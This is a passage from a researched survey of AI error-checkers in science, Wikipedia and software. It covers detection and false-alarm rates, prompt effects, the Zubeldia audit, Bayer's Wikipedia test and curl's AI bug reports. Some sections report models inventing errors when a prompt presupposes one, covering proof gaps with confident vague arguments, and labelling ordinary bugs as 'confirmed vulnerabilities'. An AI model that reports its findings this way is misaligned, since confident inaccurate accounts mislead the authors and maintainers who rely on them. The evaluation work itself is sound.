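In FLAWS, the models had to rank their ten passages by importance, so the results also show how much each additional flag adds. GPT-5's top three passages contained 19.2% of the errors, and the next seven brought the total to 39.1%. On average, each of the top three added about 6 percentage points and each of the other seven about 3. Someone short of time can reasonably read only the top three, but will miss about half of the errors the model found.

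*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports some of the lowest detection rates for general-purpose models. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and verified that a reader could detect each one. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, tables and figures. Giving the models the figures made detection worse. Both models were already old by 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about current checkers. The gain from the added instruction suggests that models may not check thoroughly for errors when asked only for a review.

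Few of these studies measure false alarms, and a checker that flags too much can still score well on recall. In Litvak's results, the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) measures both recall and false alarms on legal texts with planted citation errors. Models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but the wrong passage, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions, often because they judged a passage on the same topic to be sufficient support. No model combined a low false-positive rate with high recall on these wrong-passage errors.

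### The Zubeldia audit

The audit that Zubeldia and colleagues published in November 2026 measures both detection and false alarms on whole research papers. They took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, each group from a single day in 2026 that was too recent for any of the models to have seen the papers in training. Each paper had four versions. One was a clean copy, and each of the other three contained up to four planted errors, one of each type:

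- Citation errors misreport the cited work, for example by turning an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower one.
- Numerical errors are inconsistencies such as 140 dwarf galaxies in the abstract and 14 in the text.
- Mathematical errors include flipped signs, missing terms and wrong formulas.
- General issues range from typos to contradictions between sections and sweeping claims without support.

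Each of the 357 errors was subtle, clear or blatant. Spreading them over three copies kept each copy closer to a normal paper, which wouldn't contain a dozen added errors.

Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six were single calls to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a prompt of nearly 6,000 words. Two used the same prompts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run programs and fetch papers. Three were publicly available review tools, and one was Skepthical, the researchers' own system. The table shows the share of planted errors that the main systems found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

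| System and prompt | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
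| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| GPT-5.5, long | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, long | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

The choice of model has the largest effect on how many errors are found. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service the researchers ran only on astrophysics, found 41% of the errors. The other two public reviewers are small open models that their developers trained for paper reviewing or error detection. They found under 3% of the errors even in machine learning, their own field.

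Citation errors in astrophysics are the weak spot for nearly every system in the table, because noticing one usually requires knowing the cited source.

The false alarms come from flags on the clean copies. Apart from the two small open models, every system had a false discovery rate below 9% on astrophysics, and six of nine were below 10% on machine learning. The other three, the single models with the long prompt, had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%. The rates could not be this low under SPOT's rule, which would count every flag on a clean copy as false. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, but the judges found only three of them clearly false, because the clean copies are ordinary preprints with plenty of defects. Three is a small count, so if the flags are independent, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%.

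The rate of false alarms varies widely by type of flag. The judges found 30% of mathematics flags false on astrophysics and 67% on machine learning, compared with 3% of general-issue flags. Mathematics flags made up half of all false alarms. This is plausible, because a reader can confirm a contradiction between two sections by looking at both, while checking an objection to an equation requires redoing the derivation, and the model can make a mistake at any step. An author with limited time should probably take the general issues more or less at face value and spend that time checking the mathematics flags.

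### What prompts, tools and retrieval change

User reports about RoastMyPost suggested that asking a model for errors leads it to report false ones. The audit tests this more directly with a third prompt, of 471 words, which tells the model to examine citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency. The prompt includes a short example of each but little guidance on how to check them. The next table gives false discovery rates on the clean copies, again with astrophysics first.

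| System | One sentence | 471 words | About 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% / 6% | 19% / 11% | 5% / 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% / 9% | 17% / 21% | 3% / 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% / 4% | 27% / 21% | 6% / 23% |
| Claude Code | 7% / 7% | 17% / 12% | 4% / 7% |

The middle prompt raised the false discovery rate in all eight comparisons with the one-sentence request, but it also raised detection in each, by 8 to 38 percentage points. On astrophysics, most of the extra false alarms were mathematics flags, which the models had rarely raised when writing a referee report. Naming a type of error makes a model look for it and report both real and imaginary examples.

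Detailed instructions can partly reverse the increase. On astrophysics, the long prompt brought the rates back down to between 3% and 6%. Detection stayed about the same for Claude, rose for Gemini and fell for GPT-5.5. On machine learning, the prompt clearly lowered the rate only for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code. Long instructions are worth trying, but they don't work reliably.

The finding that most systems have rates below 10% covers only the shortest and longest prompts. With the middle prompt, every rate is above 10%. That prompt names the things to check in a few hundred words, which is roughly what a careful user would write.

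Tools help when a model uses them. On astrophysics papers, Claude Code with the long prompt found 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 points more of the mathematical errors than a single call to the same model, because it wrote short programs to check them. It showed no reliable gain on machine-learning papers, which contain fewer equations. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code had the same tools but wrote no programs on the astrophysics papers, and it found fewer errors than the single call on both sets of papers.

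Claude Code could also fetch papers from arXiv, but according to its logs it never retrieved a cited one. Skepthical always runs a citation check, in which its software picks out the most important claims that rest on a source, downloads the cited papers and asks a model whether each paper supports the claim. On astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system in the main comparison found more than 27%. The citation check caught about half of the citation errors Skepthical found, and when it failed, the reason was usually that the software hadn't selected the relevant claim.

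Forced retrieval gave no advantage on machine learning, where Skepthical, which uses it, found 53% of citation errors and the best systems without it found 58% to 60%. The models seem to know that literature already. Someone familiar with the field could have spotted 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning without opening the source, compared with only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. Some papers, for instance, credited a well-known method to the wrong authors. These easier errors account for about a quarter of the difference between the single models' results in the two fields, and the rest comes from better detection of comparable errors in machine learning. Retrieval is therefore most useful for subjects the model knows poorly, which probably include most specialist fields and anything recent.

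Skepthical guards against false alarms at each step of checking a paper's numbers. Two models from different companies list the paper's numerical statements, each with a verbatim quotation, and the software keeps only the statements on which both agree. A third model then extracts the number from the quotation without seeing what the others reported. If the answers match, ordinary code does the arithmetic. A misreading gets through these steps only if all three models make the same one. Another model looks for inconsistencies that these steps miss, and the report marks that model's findings as unverified.

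Skepthical's extra machinery did little to improve detection. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's 71% and 77%. But Skepthical's false discovery rates were much lower, at 2.8% and 4.0%, compared with 17.1% and 21.4% for GPT-5.5. If those figures are right, verification mainly saves the reader time. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while single calls averaged around $0.50 and took one or two minutes. That is a small expense compared with the time a scientist would need to dismiss several bad flags.

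How a system divides a paper also affects what share of the errors it finds. Nguyen and colleagues compared three arrangements of the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on papers in which they had planted errors. A single prompt for the whole paper found 31% of the errors. OpenAIReview, a program that goes through the passages in order and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, found 56%. Another program, 'coarse, has separate agents review the sections in parallel and then filters their comments. It found only 21%. This result is consistent with the trouble RoastMyPost had with chunks, although 'coarse also has an agent that looks at the whole paper.

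Part of OpenAIReview's gain comes from making more comments. On another set of papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 13 comments per paper with OpenAIReview and fewer than 4 with the single prompt. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure precision on the planted errors, but people who used OpenAIReview online complained most about false positives and nitpicks.

### Who judged the flags

The audit's low false discovery rates depend on how Zubeldia and colleagues decided whether a flag was false, and three features of their method leave room for doubt.

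The false-alarm rate is lenient on debatable flags. Tentative points were removed before judging, and flags with an ambiguous verdict count toward the total but not as false alarms. A rate of 5% therefore means that 5% of the definite flags were clearly wrong. The rate will be higher for an author who also considers the ambiguous flags a waste of time.

The researchers checked the mathematics flags with Skepthical's own mathematics module. If the module wrongly rejects correct flags, it makes the other systems look worse than they are. Skepthical would be less affected, because flags that came from the module have already passed the same kind of check. It would still be affected somewhat, because its other components found most of the planted mathematics errors that Skepthical caught.

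The module identified only 7 of the 42 mathematics errors planted in the astrophysics papers, which is some reason to doubt its judgment. It may still judge flags well, because judging a flag is easier than finding an error, since the flag already points to the equation. But the figures of 30% and 67% for mathematics flags are less certain than they look, as is Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 on false alarms. Mathematics flags account for half of the audit's false alarms, so even if the module was wrong to reject every one of them, the overall false discovery rate would only halve. The module could also have approved flags that were wrong, which would make the true rate higher.

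Models did nearly all of the other judging. Three models from different companies decided whether a review had found each planted error. One of the researchers repeated the task for one paper without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

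False alarms are harder to judge because there is no planted error to compare a flag with. On general issues, the correlation between any two judges' verdicts was only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for detection. The low figure of 3% for false general-issue flags comes from this panel's verdicts, which no person checked. Models may also all tend to accept criticism that sounds reasonable, in which case their majority vote would approve flags that an expert in the field would reject.

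## Expert checks of errors that models find in published texts

In the Zubeldia audit, models decided which flags were false. Researchers can instead run a checker on published texts and have human judges verify every flag. This measures precision directly, on mistakes that real authors made, but reveals very little about recall. The result also depends on which texts the researchers chose and how hard the judges tried to refute each flag.

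### A GPT-5 checker on machine-learning papers

Bianchi and colleagues used this design in their December 2025 study. GPT-5 first reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, with instructions to ignore novelty and writing style. A second call to GPT-5 then rechecks each flag, deletes those that look false and marks the serious ones. The researchers measured precision only for the final list, so it is unclear how many false alarms the second call removed.

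The 2,500 papers came from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and the journal TMLR, and nearly all received at least one flag. Experts checked 316 flags from 60 of these papers and found 263 correct, a precision of 83%. The margin of sampling error is about four percentage points in either direction, and larger if flags on the same paper tend to be right or wrong together.

A bigger worry is that all 60 papers came from the 27% in which the checker had reported a serious mistake. This could bias the precision in either direction. Papers with a serious flag may have more errors than average, which would raise the precision. But serious flags often concern proofs, and half of the false alarms in the Zubeldia audit were about mathematics, so the precision could also be lower on these papers. If the 60 papers are typical of those with a serious flag, such papers contain only about 31% of all flags.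 If the precision on the remaining papers were 70%, the overall precision would be about 74%.

The researchers who built the tool were also the judges. They assigned the papers to one another at random, so they were probably not always specialists in the subject. This may have raised the figure a little, because a confident explanation is easier to accept than to refute. The figure is still in line with the result from Kim, Yoon and colleagues, where scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct.

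At least some of the judging was thorough. One paper contained a theorem that a certain neural network never gives two different graphs the same code, and the checker objected to a step in the proof. Rather than just confirm a gap in the proof, the human reviewer showed that the theorem itself is false. In the reviewer's counterexample, one graph has two unconnected nodes numbered 0 and 2, which the network turns into 1 and 3. The other graph has nodes numbered 1 and 3, which the network turns into 0 and 2. The code pools the original and new numbers without regard to order, so both graphs get the same code, built from 0, 1, 2 and 3.

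The false alarms typically came from unusual notation or from the software that converts pages into text. One paper correctly stated that an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the conversion lost the square root and the checker flagged 1/*n* as a mistake. Another paper precisely defined Z as a probability vector, but the checker reported that it was not one, probably because most of the literature uses Z for something else. The researchers found conversion errors fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanations.

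The checker also proposes corrections, which are less reliable than its flags. For 240 confirmed mistakes, it proposed 207 corrections, of which 157 were right. That is 75.8% of the corrections, the figure the researchers report, but only 65% of the mistakes. Someone who applied every correction without checking it would do even worse, because correcting a false alarm damages a correct passage.

The researchers measured the checker's 60% recall on errors they had planted in five of their own papers. The checker did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%). Newer models probably miss fewer errors. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (2026), a Polish news report, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors planted in a set of medical papers.

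The checker's precision and recall give a rough estimate of how many mistakes a paper contains. It raised 4.66 flags per paper, and at 83% precision about 3.9 of them would be right. If those are 60% of all the mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5, most of them minor. This estimate assumes that the audited papers are typical and that planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones, and neither assumption is certain.

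### The reported rise in errors

Bianchi and colleagues also conclude that mistakes are becoming more common. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* (2026), a news agency report, described the NeurIPS finding as a 55% rise in objective errors. But the finding is based on counts of unverified flags, and the study gives only one precision figure for all years. If precision fell over the period, some of the extra flags are false alarms.

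The next table shows how far precision would have to fall to cancel the rise completely, assuming that 90% of flags were right in the first year. The last column gives the resulting average precision over all years, to compare with the 83% in the audit.

| Venue | Flags per paper, first and last year | Precision needed in the last year | Average precision implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2021 to 2025 | 3.8 → 5.9 | 58% | 73% |
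| ICLR, 2018 to 2025 | 4.1 → 5.2 | 71% | 82% |
| TMLR, 2022–23 to 2025 | 5.0 → 5.5 | 82% | 85% |

False alarms could explain the entire rise at ICLR and TMLR without contradicting the audit. At NeurIPS they probably explain only part of it. For them to explain all of it, precision would have had to fall to 58%, and average precision would then be well below the audited figure.

One reason to expect some decline is that GPT-5 knows less about recent work, so it may wrongly flag more of it. The checker also had more text to flag from 2024, when NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file. The count still rose when the researchers limited the checker to the first ten pages, so appendices don't fully explain the increase. But those pages may now contain more equations than they used to, in which case mistakes per paper would rise even if authors were as careful as before.

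Experts could test whether precision dropped sharply by judging about 50 flags from 2021 and 50 from 2025 without knowing each flag's year. Until then, the rise at NeurIPS is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the other two rises are weak evidence.

### Wikipedia's featured articles

Tilman Bayer's *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025) describes a smaller test with a much simpler checker. Every day for a month from October 2025, Bayer gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5 with extended thinking, a link to the article featured on Wikipedia's main page and the prompt "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page." Featured articles, which make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles, have passed a review for accuracy. Bayer, who has edited Wikipedia since 2003, investigated each flagged error himself and found at least one valid error in 28 of the 31 articles.

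He published a verdict on every flag but no overall precision. His table contains verdicts on 56 flags, of which he confirmed 38. He fixed 35 of the confirmed errors and left the other three for later. The table below also separates the first flag in each answer from any that followed.

| Bayer's verdict | First flag in the answer | Later flags | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 24 | 14 | 38 |
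| Rejected | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Inconclusive or not applicable | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 31 | 25 | 56 |

So 68% of the flags were right, or 75% excluding the five he left undecided. Both figures are lower than the 83% for Bianchi and colleagues' checker, which also ran on GPT-5 but had a verification pass. That pass may explain the gap, but so may the different texts and judges.

Some of the confirmed errors were easy to see once pointed out. The summary box for 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave it 70 floors, while the article's introduction said 67. An apparent vandal had changed the number in 2020, and the error stayed for over five years. Confirming other errors required outside evidence. The article on a 2019 snooker tournament said that Neil Robertson had needed "four snookers" in the second-last frame of the final, but match reports said one. A week before the article appeared on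 the main page, a copy editor had apparently misread "foul shots" as "four" and rewritten the sentence to match.

The wrong flags could look as well researched as the correct ones. In the article on the video game *Terraria*, ChatGPT flagged the sales figure of 64 million copies because one of the cited sources was about a different game, *The Witcher 3*. But Bayer opened that source and found a sentence that gave the 64 million figure for *Terraria*. In an article on an ancient siege of Tunis, ChatGPT flagged the claim that some rebel towns came under siege in March 237 BC, because the Greek historian Polybius gives no month. The article relied on a modern book that gives the month, but more tentatively than the article does. Bayer suspects that ChatGPT had no access to the book and relied too much on a text that was free online.

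About five of the 13 rejected flags were probably caused by a faulty conversion of the page. ChatGPT reported an empty price conversion, a doubled comma, a missing hyphen and missing translations, but all of these looked fine to Bayer. It also misread a table. As with the lost square root, the model was checking a text that differed from the one readers see. A person can quickly rule out this kind of false alarm by looking at the page.

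Other flags took far longer to check. ChatGPT gave 2002 as the year the red-billed quelea, a bird, first appeared on the island of Réunion, while the article gave 2000. Bayer went through several French sources and the article's editing history, found evidence for 2001, and could not rule out that the article was wrong too. He suspects that an early contributor meant "in the 2000s" and that a later editor mistakenly changed the phrase to the year 2000.

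Bayer's verdicts can be disputed. One article said that two British coins of the same diameter, the fourpence and the threepence, "could not co-exist". ChatGPT objected that both had circulated for ten years, and Bayer changed the sentence, though he found the point nitpicky. Another editor replied that the original was not an error, because it takes time to discover that two coins are incompatible, and that Bayer's new wording expressed a doubt that was not in the source. If that editor is right, the change made the article slightly worse, and the count would fall to 37 of 56 flags and 27 of 31 articles.

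Several editors also objected to the headline because Bayer had tested 31 of more than 6,800 featured articles. The small sample matters less than they suggested, since 28 out of 31 is compatible with a true share between about 75% and 97%. A better objection was that the main page favours variety and recently promoted articles, so the sample may not be typical. In any case, a long article can easily contain "at least one error". At the 3.3% rate of contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found, an article with 100 facts has about a 97% chance of containing at least one contradiction.

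### What a prompt that presupposes an error does

Bayer's prompt did not give ChatGPT the option of reporting that an article was correct, and it never did so in 31 attempts. ChatGPT flagged six possible errors in the three articles where Bayer confirmed none. He rejected three of the six and could not determine whether the other three were errors.

Models also tend to accept a prompt's assumptions. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, report that a model asked to prove a false conjecture will often cover gaps in the proof with confident but vague arguments. They recommend neutral wording such as "prove or refute". Similarly, someone using a model to check a text could ask whether it contains errors and say that "none" is an acceptable answer.

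But the pressure to find something explains only some of the wrong flags on Wikipedia. Nine of the 13 that Bayer rejected were later flags, added after ChatGPT had already named one supposed error. Many of these were labeled "optional cleanup", "if you want a second fix" or something similar. In 11 articles, ChatGPT raised only one flag, and Bayer accepted all 11. In the other 20, he accepted 27 of 45 flags, or 60%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an editor with little time should start with the first flag and be more suspicious of later ones.

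One of the extras led to a dispute about its cause. ChatGPT correctly noticed that the article on John Bullock Clark, a Confederate politician, gave the wrong end date for his term, but it falsely added that Clark had served only in the second session of the Confederate Congress. An editor who works on the period cited a book that places him in the first session, and said that the tool makes things up when it can't find an answer online. Bayer replied that ChatGPT had already found a real error, as requested, so it had no need to invent one and had more likely misread a symbol in a table.

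The editor also objected that few people will check flags as carefully as Bayer did. Only 68% of ChatGPT's flags were correct, but Bayer rejected the mistaken ones before editing Wikipedia. He also wrote his own corrections instead of using ChatGPT's. For the two coins, the source ChatGPT cited didn't support the wording it suggested.

In a trial by Semnani and colleagues, experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies in the same amount of time with help from CLAIRE. Given one inconsistent fact and one consistent fact, the best automatic system working without people rated the inconsistent one as more suspicious only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

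### From black spatulas to old databases

Interest in checking published papers in bulk grew after a widely reported study found worrying amounts of flame retardants in black plastic kitchenware. A simple arithmetic error had made the danger look ten times as great as it was. FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers* reports that two AI experts pointed out that briefly asking a language model to check the maths could sometimes catch the error. Steve Newman, an entrepreneur, suggested trying this on many papers, and volunteers joined him in the Black Spatula Project. The project set out to learn how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which prompts and models work best.

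A second project, YesNoError, started at about the same time. By early 2025, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, YesNoError had analysed more than 37,000 papers and the Black Spatula Project about 500. Analysing a paper cost the Black Spatula Project between 15 cents and several dollars, and the project's false-alarm rate was around 10%.

That rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of flags or of papers. If 10% of flags were wrong, the project had better precision than Bianchi and colleagues did with a newer model, which would be surprising. If 10% of papers received a false alarm, the same rate across YesNoError's 37,000 papers would affect 3,700 of them. YesNoError listed papers with supposed errors on its website before people had checked most of them. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* notes that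 some researchers worried about false positives and damage to reputations, which seems reasonable under either reading.

Newman told *Nature* that the biggest bottleneck was finding experts to check the flags. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers for less than $0.50 each, or at most $1,250 in total. It raised about 11,650 flags, and the researchers judged under 3% of them. The scientists who worked for Kim, Yoon and colleagues spent about ten minutes per criticism. At that pace, checking every flag would take one person about a year of full-time work. YesNoError planned to attract checkers by paying them in cryptocurrency. That may produce more verdicts, but someone still has to check whether they are right.

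By August 2026, *Nature* was reporting on errors in much older literature. According to Qazinform's summary, Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict boiling points, and the predictions kept differing from the values in a standard reference database more than 75 years old. Pios first assumed that the model was wrong, but he checked the original papers and found that the errors were in the database. Some of the values came from inaccurate measurements that had been repeated in reference works for a century.

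Pios's model was not being used to find errors, so nothing in its task encouraged false ones. Each disagreement was still only a possible error until he had read the original paper. The story also doesn't show how often such disagreements come from model errors, because a chemist who traces one to a bad prediction has nothing to announce.

The same report describes a harsher test of new papers, in which researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents extract the main claims from 168 papers accepted for talks at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and rerun the experiments where possible. Ninety-two of the papers had at least five testable claims. Of those 92, the agents reproduced more than two claims in 34 papers and more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

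Papers that AI agents fail to reproduce are not necessarily wrong. A Russian news report, *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), describes an attempt to reproduce astronomy papers with AI agents. For one paper, the researchers chose 12 ways of analysing the same data in advance, and the resulting distances ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one matched the published value of about 2.70. The analysis needed a small correction to the raw measurements, which was described in the paper, but the agents did not realise how much it mattered until they saw its effect on the results. In 11 of 13 papers from *Nature*, the researchers found ambiguities that allowed more than one way to carry out the analysis.

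A failed reproduction can mean that the agent made a mistake, that the paper leaves out a step or that the result is wrong. Working out which of these happened takes much longer than confirming that a table contradicts the text. The SAI Labs figures are better evidence that papers are hard to reproduce from their text and materials than that their results are false.

### A flaw in a cryptography paper

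Some flagged errors are worth extensive checking. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted a paper that claimed a long-sought result in cryptography, a SNARG that needed only a standard assumption called learning with errors, which cryptographers believe holds even against quantum computers. A SNARG is a very short proof that lets anyone quickly confirm the result of a long computation. Earlier constructions relied on idealised assumptions or extremely impractical methods. Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, recalls that the community celebrated the result, and that a few days later Guan announced a bug that she and Yogev could not fix.

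A Gemini model inside Google had found the error. Woodruff and colleagues used a single prompt that told the model to write a review, criticise its own findings and check them for invented errors, revise the review, and then repeat the criticism and revision. They chose this prompt because simply asking the model to check a proof often led to superficial reviews or invented errors.

The flaw was that the construction didn't fully satisfy the definition it was meant to meet. The method uses random numbers to compress a long proof into a short digest, called a shadow. The definition required two valid proofs that agree on the part under inspection to give the same shadow for every choice of random numbers, but the construction guaranteed this only with high probability. A cheater doesn't have to choose the numbers at random, so they could search for the rare values at which the shadows differ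 and use them to produce a convincing proof of a false statement.

Google's researchers sent the criticism to two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who confirmed that the flaw was fatal to the main theorem. Guan and Yogev agreed, withdrew the central claim and kept other parts of the paper. Few flagged errors get such strong confirmation, from both independent experts and the people with the most reason to dispute them.

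The review also flagged other, less relevant issues, which the experts called noise. Mohnblatt points out that this doesn't establish whether any of those flags were false, and asks how the method would perform on a large sample of papers. Woodruff and colleagues chose the case because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such a review finds a fatal flaw.

This case does show why low precision can be acceptable when a lot depends on a text. If the review had contained 30 flags, each had taken an expert two hours to check, and only this one had been right, the experts would have spent 60 hours at a precision of about 3%. Other cryptographers could easily have lost more time than that by building on a false theorem. This flag also took little effort to check relative to its importance, because it identified the definition and the section that failed to meet it.

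A model can correctly identify an error in a proof and still suggest a bad fix. Another group in the same collection believed it had finished proving a theorem about networks of predictors, and asked Gemini to look for flaws. The model found a real flaw and suggested a fix, but the fix required an assumption that the researchers considered unreasonable, so they had to take a different approach.

Flagged mathematical errors are easiest to verify when they come with a counterexample. Woodruff and colleagues gave Gemini a 2015 paper on assigning items to people as the items arrive, and asked it to find and solve an open question. Gemini chose a conjecture that one average gain is never larger than another, and constructed a case with three items and two people in which the first is 20.43 and the second 20.30. Three items can arrive in only six orders, so a person can work through them by hand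 to confirm that the conjecture is false.

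## Records of a software project that receives AI bug reports

Unlike researchers who audit a checker, software maintainers can't choose how many flags to judge, because strangers send them new ones every day and any one could describe a security hole that attackers can use.

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It grew out of a tool from 1996, and its code now runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, in about thirty billion installations by the maintainers' rough estimate. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, regularly publishes what became of the security reports that people send in.

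A security report claims that something in the code is wrong and that an attacker could exploit it. The flaw is a vulnerability if both claims are true, and an ordinary bug if only the first is. AI tools have become much better at finding flaws than at judging whether an attacker could exploit them.

### Junk reports and the end of the bug bounty

The curl project began paying rewards for genuine vulnerabilities in 2019 and had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them by July 2025. By then, anyone could use a language model to write a plausible report without understanding the code. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. He suspected that people had also used language models for many of the other bad reports, but he couldn't tell.

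On 26 January 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the program would close at the end of that month. Three months later, the junk reports had stopped. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15% to 16% of reports were now vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the surge in AI reports. Many more of the other reports described real bugs.

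Better models probably contributed at least as much to the change as the end of the rewards did. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all recently stopped paying for reports.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code, and the maintainers received the results on 6 May. The list was shorter than they had expected, with five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities" (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026).

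The security team spent several hours on the five findings. It accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, so Stenberg counted them as false positives.

"Confirmed" meant that a finding had passed the scan's own verification. Several agents read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate against the source code before recording it. This seems to have worked well for deciding whether the code was faulty, since Stenberg found barely any false positives among the about twenty other bugs that the scan listed but did not call vulnerabilities. But rechecking the source code could not filter out findings that were wrong for other reasons, such as when the manual warns users about the behaviour or no real application would ever trigger it.

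Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, since earlier AI tools had led to more fixes in curl. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry thought the result had more to do with how secure curl already was than with Mythos. The 200 to 300 fixes that earlier AI tools had prompted in the previous eight to ten months support that view, because Stenberg himself notes that each round of fixes makes the next bug harder to find.

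A single scan can also miss vulnerabilities. The Mythos scan in May reported none in how curl manages memory, but in September Luna Tong of Anthropic found one with another of the company's tools, OSS Scanner. If the faulty code was already there in May, Mythos missed it. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on a machine that was uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. curl had published only two other vulnerabilities of that severity since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

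### The November batch

At the end of October, one of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, which Anthropic runs on widely used open-source programs. Early on 5 November, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdict on all 45.

| Verdict | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
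| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 flags, 41 identified something wrong with the code, so 4 (9%) were false by that standard. The email described all 45 as vulnerabilities, but only 5 were, so 40 (89%) were false by that stricter standard. The maintainers also downgraded one of those five from medium to low severity.

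Both figures are false discovery rates for the same flags from the same judges. The 9% rate is relevant to a programmer who wants a list of things to fix, and the 89% rate to someone deciding whether to warn the public about security holes.

The completely wrong flag was the most dangerous of the 45. It reported curl's correct method as a flaw and proposed an inferior replacement, which would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A project that applied every suggested patch automatically because 91% of the flags were right would have added a security hole to its code. Some of the other patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to study the problem and write the fix. Bianchi and colleagues likewise found that their checker's corrections were less reliable than its flags.

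Stenberg also compared the batch with the other reports that curl received in 2026. On average, about 43% of those described an ordinary bug. He says only that more than 11% were vulnerabilities, so the table uses the lower end of his April figure.

| | November batch | Other reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 11% | about 15% |
| Ordinary bug | 80% | about 43% |
| Neither | 9% | about 42% |

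The last figure is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and it may include duplicates of earlier reports as well as false alarms. Even so, the scanner was far better than the typical sender at finding real defects, though no better at recognising which of them were vulnerabilities. Stenberg described the reports as high quality but said they labelled things as vulnerabilities much too readily.

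The lower share of vulnerabilities, 11% against about 15%, is weak evidence that the scanner was worse than other senders at finding them. By November the maintainers had raised the standard for counting a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability. The share would have been 16% if they had accepted two more of the 45, and the stricter standard could easily account for those two.

### Where a bug becomes a vulnerability

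People also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability, then decided it was just a bug, as he wrote in his weekly email of 18 April 2026. In his email of 11 April 2026, he wrote that only one of the seven reports that arrived in a single week was a vulnerability, and that the main problem in several recent reports was unclear documentation.

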